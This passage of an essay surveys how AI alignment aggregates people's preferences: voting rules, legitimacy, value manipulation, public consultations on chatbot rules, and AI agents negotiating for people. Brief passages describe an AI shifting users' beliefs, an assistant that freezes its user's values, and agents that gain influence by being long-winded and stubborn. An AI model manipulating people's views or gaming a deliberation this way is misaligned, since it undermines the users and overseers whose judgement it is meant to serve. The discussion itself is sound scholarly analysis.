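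This makes some hard problems easy to solve. The adjustable numbers inside a system affect people's welfare in complicated ways, but each person's welfare is a simple sum over the parts of the impact. A designer can therefore look for the impact with the highest total welfare and add limits, such as a floor on each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best impact with a floor also maximises a weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise drop below the floor, so choosing a floor is another way to choose weights.

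They also show that pooling everyone's choices has the same effect on each person as picking an annotator at random for each question and following her choice, provided the training questions match those the system will face and it answers with the fitted probabilities. In the second row of the recipe table, such a system would give P 44 per cent of the time.

Following a random person has one attraction, which is that nobody gains by lying. An annotator's answer matters only if the system picks her, and then she does best by giving her real preference. The cost is a lower total. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss from four sets of real choices:

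| Choices about | Whose choices | Total lost by following random people |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | People comparing two patients by five features | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 2,387 annotators | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 19 people with a stake in a food charity | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | Visitors to the Moral Machine | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. People choosing between patients or food recipients mostly agreed about which features counted in an option's favour, but differed over how much they counted. In the other two sets, people often disagreed about whether a feature counted in an option's favour.

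When a system chose between chatbot answers, maximising total welfare, pooling everyone's choices and following randomly chosen people each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Guaranteeing every annotator a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered the average, and most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

These numbers come from a logistic fit to each person's choices, so somebody who answers consistently gets larger weights than somebody who wavers, and counts for more in the total, even if both care equally. In the kidney data, people who saw the same question twice changed their answer 6.9 per cent of the time. The results also don't all clearly measure welfare. The people who compared kidney patients were giving moral views about who should get a kidney. When a system "harms" one of them, it goes against her opinion, and the profile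 has no row for the patient who goes without a kidney.

Designers must also choose what to ask people. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) object to asking which of two patients should get an organ, because that is a question about means. They instead asked people about 40 questions each, comparing the overall results of different policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery. They then searched for the policy that best fitted the combined answers. By that standard, the current American policy for hearts achieves 66 per cent of what would have been possible with hindsight, and theirs achieves 95 per cent. Because the same answers were used to choose the new policy and to score it, the comparison shows that the search worked, but not that these participants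 had the right priorities.

### Whether a poll can replace moral judgement

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that designers can't escape moral questions by asking the public. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum of earlier sections, whose argument they build on.) Their example is a program that must decide whether to censor "Napalm Girl", a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked child. They distinguish three kinds of aggregation that the decision might involve.

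*Value aggregation* combines the considerations for and against an option. Censoring the picture protects a child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up has the opposite effects and also respects the picture's public-domain status. If the program counts the points in favour of each option, leaving the picture up wins by two to one. If any point against an option rules it out, the program can permit neither option.

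*Uncertainty aggregation* combines an option's value across possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose leaving the picture up is worth 4 if the audience is mostly adults and −6 if it is mostly children, and censoring it is worth 0. The program should leave it up if the chance of a mostly adult audience is above 60 per cent. Baum and Slavkovik treat doubts about which moral theory is right in the same way, by averaging the theories' recommendations. This requires a common scale for the theories, just as adding up utilities requires one for people.

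*Social aggregation* combines the preferences or judgements of different people, as voting systems and reward models do. Designers often turn to it because they can't agree on the other two. Everyone who answers a poll about the photograph still has to weigh dignity against history and guess who will see it, and the poll records their conclusions but not their reasoning. Designers must also still make the three decisions Seth Baum identifies, about standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum and Slavkovik therefore say that social aggregation "merely relocates" the moral choices, often to places where they are harder to see.

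They add that some decisions shouldn't be made by poll. If a woman wants her phone to block nude pictures, it doesn't matter what a million other users find acceptable. Training separate models for different groups or users, which Halpern and colleagues also discuss, can accommodate such wishes. It doesn't help with the car or the kidney, where one decision has to serve everyone.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues defend the use of explicit voting methods. According to Baum and Slavkovik, Conitzer and colleagues emphasise that a method should resist manipulation, should not be swayed by near-copies of an option, and should ignore who gave which answer. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that developers who train on people's choices are already aggregating them, so they can't avoid picking a rule,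 and that social choice theory lets everyone see which rule it is and compare it with others.

This reply is good but limited. Because of one badly worded sentence, a developer who had never heard of Borda scores could train a chatbot to give the advice of a 45 per cent minority 93 per cent of the time. Fixing that doesn't require a theory of how honest brothers should be. Baum and Slavkovik accept that resisting copies and manipulation is relatively uncontroversial. They are less sure about ignoring who gave which answer, since a person's culture and experience may justify giving her view more weight on some questions.

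No voting rule can account for the preferences of people the developers never asked. If they had hired only annotators without allergies, all 100 would have preferred the recipe without the warning, and every sensible rule would have ranked it first.

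## What could make an aggregated ranking legitimate

Somebody with a nut allergy could object to that recipe by saying that leaving out the warning was wrong, that asking only people without allergies was unfair, or that a software company had no right to decide what safety advice she gets. These complaints raise three separate questions about any ranking: whether it is correct, whether the procedure behind it is fair, and whether this particular body has the right to impose it.

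Suppose the clinic is the best use of the town's empty building. A software firm in another city works this out without asking anyone, changes the locks and sends in builders. Its ranking is correct, but the firm has no right to decide how the building is used. Giving every resident an equal vote beforehand would have made the procedure fairer without giving the firm that right. Now suppose the elected council picks the clinic because the mayor's brother sells medical equipment. The council has the right to decide, and its answer is correct, but people who wanted the garden can still complain about how it decided. Finally, suppose the council holds an honest vote, and Ben and Chloe outvote Ana because they don't realise how ill she is. The council has the right to decide and has followed a fair procedure, but its answer is wrong.

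A decision is *legitimate* when people who disagree with it have reason to accept it. Ana may have good reason to accept the vote and campaign for a different result next year, but the vote gives her no reason to think the garden does more good. Neuman (2026) writes in *Justice After Identity* that strong support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just.

A decision needs more authority when it affects people who can't opt out of it. A person who dislikes a chatbot's rules can often use another chatbot, but a pedestrian has no such choice about the rules a self-driving car follows when its brakes fail.

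### Why ask society at all

Seth Baum's paper separating standing, measurement and aggregation collects the reasons people give for designing machines around society's views. Some think people should have a say in decisions that affect them, as in the American slogan "no taxation without representation". Some designers would rather not settle ethical questions themselves. Others think combining many views gives better results than relying on one.

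The argument that crowds are wise can also justify taking away people's say. Suppose the town is choosing between two buildings, one of which would do more good. Ana, who knows the health service well, identifies it 90 per cent of the time, while Ben and Chloe each do so 60 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among the three is right about 79 per cent of the time, so the town would do better to let Ana decide alone. Someone who supports voting only because crowds are wise should agree to that, unlike someone who thinks Ben and Chloe are entitled to a say.

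Bigger crowds don't always help either. If each of the three were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 35 per cent of the time. Baum quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences", in which case consulting more people could make a machine worse. The crowd also can't supply the standard for judging its own answers, so a designer who relies on its wisdom has already chosen that standard. Letting people have their say was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

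Designers who want to avoid making ethical choices still have to choose whom the machine learns from. Microsoft chose to have its chatbot Tay learn from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they soon taught it to be obscene, though Microsoft hadn't chosen those values. A self-driving car that learns only from its passengers gives no weight to the other people who breathe its pollution. Baum cites a study in which self-driving cars' energy efficiency varied by 13 per cent depending on how they were programmed. Even if a car lets its passengers choose, its designers have to set a default for those who don't.

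The training technique can also favour some moral theories over others. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a total reward. That suits utilitarianism much better than a theory of rights, which forbids some acts however much good they would do. Engineers who plan to add the ethics later may therefore find some moral theories much harder to add than others.

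### Principles that people can share

Gabriel argues that even a designer who knew the true moral theory would have a problem, because building it into a powerful machine would impose it on everyone who remained unconvinced. Following Rawls, he thinks reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live, whatever evidence and arguments they hear. He therefore looks for principles that people could regard as fair despite their moral disagreements.

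Some principles may already have that kind of support. Rawls called it an *overlapping consensus* when people accept the same principle for different reasons. One person may oppose torture because she thinks life is sacred, and another because he thinks torture does more harm than good. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising basis for a worldwide consensus, but he notes a trade-off. A right not to be tortured has wide support but doesn't help the council choose between a clinic and a garden. A right to health care might help, but fewer people accept it.

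Agreement can also be shallower than it looks. According to a 2019 review that Gabriel cites, 84 documents on AI ethics converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but disagreed about what these words meant and how to apply them. Two people can both want AI to be fair even if one means only that it shouldn't be biased and the other means that everyone should share the profits. Companies wrote more of the documents than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them.

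Gabriel also considers what people would choose behind Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. He expects them to want AI that is safe and leaves room for human control, and perhaps AI that does the most for the worst off. But Rawls and Harsanyi drew different rules from thought experiments like this, so which rule to choose is still in dispute. And people who would have agreed to a rule still haven't agreed to it, just as a shop can't charge you for a coat merely because you would have bought it if asked.

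Gabriel argues that voting and public discussion can show that people have actually endorsed a set of principles, and that this endorsement makes the principles binding in a way that good arguments alone do not. He thinks weaker systems may not need democratic endorsement, but systems that make decisions for a whole country or the world may.

A vote of 51 to 49 still leaves 49 people who endorsed something else. They have reason to accept the result if the vote treated them as equals and they could win the next one. That is much less persuasive to a minority that loses every time. Gabriel also leaves open whether individuals or states should vote. One vote per state would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much weight as India. (Voting on that question would bring back the regress about who votes on who votes.)

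Gabriel returned to the subject with Geoff Keeling in *A matter of principle?* (2025), whose subtitle describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". On an approach like this, a car's passenger, a pedestrian and a neighbour kept awake by traffic can each ask for a justification of the car's behaviour. They have to agree on what counts as a fair reply to each claim, but not on a scale that ranks every possible outcome. People with different moral views may disagree about what counts as a fair reply as well.

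### A floor under the majority

Some standards may be too important to depend on agreement. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want developers to make AI as competent as possible within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Culture could influence its behaviour only within those limits. A chatbot could use local date formats, or give different advice about ageing parents in a society where families usually care for them, but it shouldn't help anyone bribe an official, even where bribery is normal.

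They support this with evidence that many people hold views AI companies publicly reject. About 30 per cent of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half the people surveyed said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. A chatbot that followed local majorities would have to accept views like these.

One objection is that the floor merely reflects the values of one culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it depends on something other than people's preferences. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They admit that choosing such benchmarks is part of a tradition, but they think AI developers have already accepted that tradition in practice.

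This is a good defence of accuracy and honesty, but the floor doesn't clearly cover the cases that make it attractive. Kazeev and Phan report that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. A chatbot there could give a parent advice on hitting a child that was accurate, honest and lawful, as long as it mentioned the evidence of harm. To refuse, it would need a further principle, such as that children have a right not to be hit, and that principle has no external benchmark of the same kind. Kazeev and Phan allow separate safety limits on requests that are lawful but harmful, but somebody must then decide which harms count.

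The floor also needs authority. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish it with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They rightly say that a legitimate process can produce bad norms. But having good norms doesn't entitle a company to impose them on everyone, and a right to challenge a rule is weaker than a power to change it. Many democracies protect some rights from ordinary majorities while letting larger majorities amend the constitution. A floor with a similar amendment rule would be easier to accept than one that only its authors could revise.

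### Whether aggregate preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to aggregate preferences as a target even for an ideal system. They imagine developers asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could produce copyrighted short stories. If most say yes, the developers have learned what users would enjoy, but not whether the chatbot ought to produce the stories. Similarly, if most annotators don't recognise a phrase as antisemitic, pooling their judgements will mark it as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto, and more weight to the people a harmful output would affect most.

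A defender of aggregation can reply that the profile should have included the authors from the start. But including them may not protect them. If 1,000 readers would each gain 1 from free copies and an author would lose 500, the total still favours copying, whereas a veto would prevent it. The defender could also count the loss of stories that authors won't write if they can't earn a living, which might reverse the total. If it doesn't, the two sides disagree about whether many small gains can justify taking someone's work.

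Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also imagine one powerful system that tries to satisfy all of humanity's preferences. They argue that no computer could work out the best plan for the whole world, much as critics of central planning argued that no planner could do this for an economy. They add that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial planner, because companies answer to investors and governments. Trying to build one could also end with its creators imposing their values on everyone.

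Those are strong reasons not to build such a system, but weaker reasons to stop judging results by how well people fare. A utilitarian could support markets, separate AI systems and strict speed limits by arguing that they produce more welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard by which we judge it. Their deeper objection is that even one person may be unable to rank some options, and that comparing different people's utilities requires a moral justification that utility theory can't supply. Sen's partial comparability partly answers this objection, since a council can often choose without exact weights, but it doesn't justify the range of weights it relies on.

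Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people affected negotiate norms for each kind of system. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. They think people can more easily agree on a short list of rules than on a scale for comparing everybody's preferences. People who can't agree can often use separate systems. The hard cases are systems that seriously affect outsiders. For these, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

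Negotiated norms depend on what happens if the parties don't agree. Suppose a company wants its delivery robots to drive on pavements at 12 kilometres an hour, and residents want them to go at 4. If the law allows any speed until the two sides agree, the company has no reason to slow down unless the residents offer it something. If the law bans the robots until then, the residents can hold out for 5, and the company may accept because slow robots are better for it than none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that bargaining should begin from a fair position. They hoped to avoid weighing one party's interests against another's, but somebody has to do that with the residents and the company to decide which law provides a fair starting position.

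Kazeev and Phan raise a different objection, which is that people with bad values may negotiate bad norms and then treat them as legitimate because everyone agreed. Others, such as babies, cattle and people not yet born, can't negotiate at all, so, as with a profile, someone would have to speak for them.

### Changing the inputs

People have a reason to rig a ranking that others treat as authoritative. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, defines manipulation as any action that changes society's aggregate values so that the result suits whoever took it. Someone can do this by changing who counts, what those who count report, or how the procedure combines their reports.

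Suppose 55 of a town's 100 voters want the garden and 45 want the clinic. Supporters of the clinic could get their way by any of these methods:

- If they get 11 of the garden's supporters struck off the list, the clinic wins by 45 to 44.
- If they persuade or frighten 6 people into changing sides, the clinic wins by 51 to 49.
- If they divide the town into five wards of 20 people, with 15 clinic supporters in each of three wards and none in the other two, the clinic wins by three wards to two.

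A machine that followed the vote would build the clinic each time, and its arithmetic would be faultless.

Baum's most extreme example is a person who kills everyone with different values. A machine designed to follow the values of everyone now alive would then adopt the killer's values, which could give people a reason to kill. He adds that genocide has already reduced the weight of Indigenous peoples' values in any count of people living today. Designers could fix the list of people whose values count before the machine starts, but that would leave out anyone born later.

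Members can also misreport their own views. Someone whose favourite option can't win may vote for whichever of the two leading options they prefer. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, under common conditions, voting rules can't remove the incentive to misreport.

Baum's definition covers good influences as well as bad ones, since an ethics class also changes people's values. Designers therefore need a way to distinguish teaching from disinformation, and they can't get it from society's aggregate values, because the dispute is about which changes to those values to allow. One possible test is whether people would keep their new view after learning how they came to hold it. That would detect many lies, but it works badly for someone whose whole upbringing has taught her to approve of it.

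An AI that follows people's views may also change them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. That was probably an improvement, but a chatbot could also spread false beliefs this way.

Tomašev and colleagues also model a less deliberate effect. Each person has an assistant that keeps a running record of her values, and the assistant's advice pulls her towards that record. At each step, the changes in her values include

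*w*(*E* − *V*) + α(*M* − *V*)

where *V* is what she values now, *E* is what would suit her circumstances, *M* is the assistant's record, *w* is how fast she learns from experience and α is how strongly the assistant pulls. Suppose *V* is 0.5, *E* is 0.9 and *M* is an outdated 0.4. If *w* is 0.1, experience moves her up by 0.04. If α is 0.4, the assistant moves her back down by 0.04, so she stays where she was. The assistant has followed her values faithfully, but it has also kept them from changing. The model assumes this pull rather than measuring it, so it shows how people's values could get stuck without showing how often they do. If it happened widely, later surveys would find people agreeing with their machines partly because of the machines.

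### What happened when developers asked the public

Some developers have tried consulting people directly. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that the people affected by a system need the power to contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about it, not just supply data. This suggests asking of each consultation who set the agenda, whether the result was binding and who could appeal.

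In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Saffron Huang and colleagues describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The researchers turned the proposals with wide support into a list of principles and trained a version of Claude on it. In tests, this version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own list, and it did about as well at language and maths. Participants helped to set the agenda by writing proposals, but Anthropic chose the question and decided how to use the answers, and participants had no right of appeal. Anthropic didn't adopt the public's list for its products, though it added a principle about respect for disability rights to the rules for Claude 3.

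OpenAI described a similar exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025). It asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank chatbot answers, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the document, and OpenAI changed some of the passages where they didn't. The company picked the test cases and decided which disagreements to act on, so the participants' rankings were only advisory.

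Mushkani describes a two-year project on AI images of public spaces that gave people more influence over the agenda. It involved 30 community organisations, and participants suggested 634 ideas about what makes such places good. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. The researchers collected 37,710 comparisons between images and used majority votes on them to train a model. In tests, people chose its images over the original model's more often than the reverse, but they also often gave a neutral answer. A neutral answer could mean that the criteria conflicted or the picture showed too little, and a training method that requires a winner and a loser cannot represent either.

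In another of Mushkani's cases, 12 people rated how inclusive 60 places on 20 streets were, and a model trained on the ratings scored about 45,000 street images. A shopkeeper whose street scored badly might reasonably want to know who the 12 were and how to challenge the score. Mushkani thinks these projects fixed their categories and rules before the people affected had any power to challenge them.

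Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI systems could represent people in discussions. They recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Each participant helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities three times, each time on a different topic and by a different method. In one method, the participant discussed the budget directly with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf. In the third, an AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself.

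Participants gave the direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, their own agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The headline result, that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, matches a questionnaire given after each method. On the scores out of 10, the agents closed only about half the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points). They did better on fairness, where their ratings did not differ significantly from those for direct discussion. But participants never argued with another human, and when asked to imagine doing so, they split evenly over whether they would prefer that or an agent.

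The researchers chose the topics and the priorities. They first let agents write policies freely, but the agents agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers then switched to budgets to force some disagreement. Nobody was going to spend the money, so the result bound no one and there was nothing to appeal against.

Their separate test of influence, with 5,947 discussions between agents for simulated people, matters more for any binding version. An agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later or asked for specific numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than giving the true ones. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those on Mistral Large had the least. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they haven't tested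 whether that would make influence more equal. Without some limit of this kind, people would gain more say over a real budget by telling their agents to be long-winded and stubborn.
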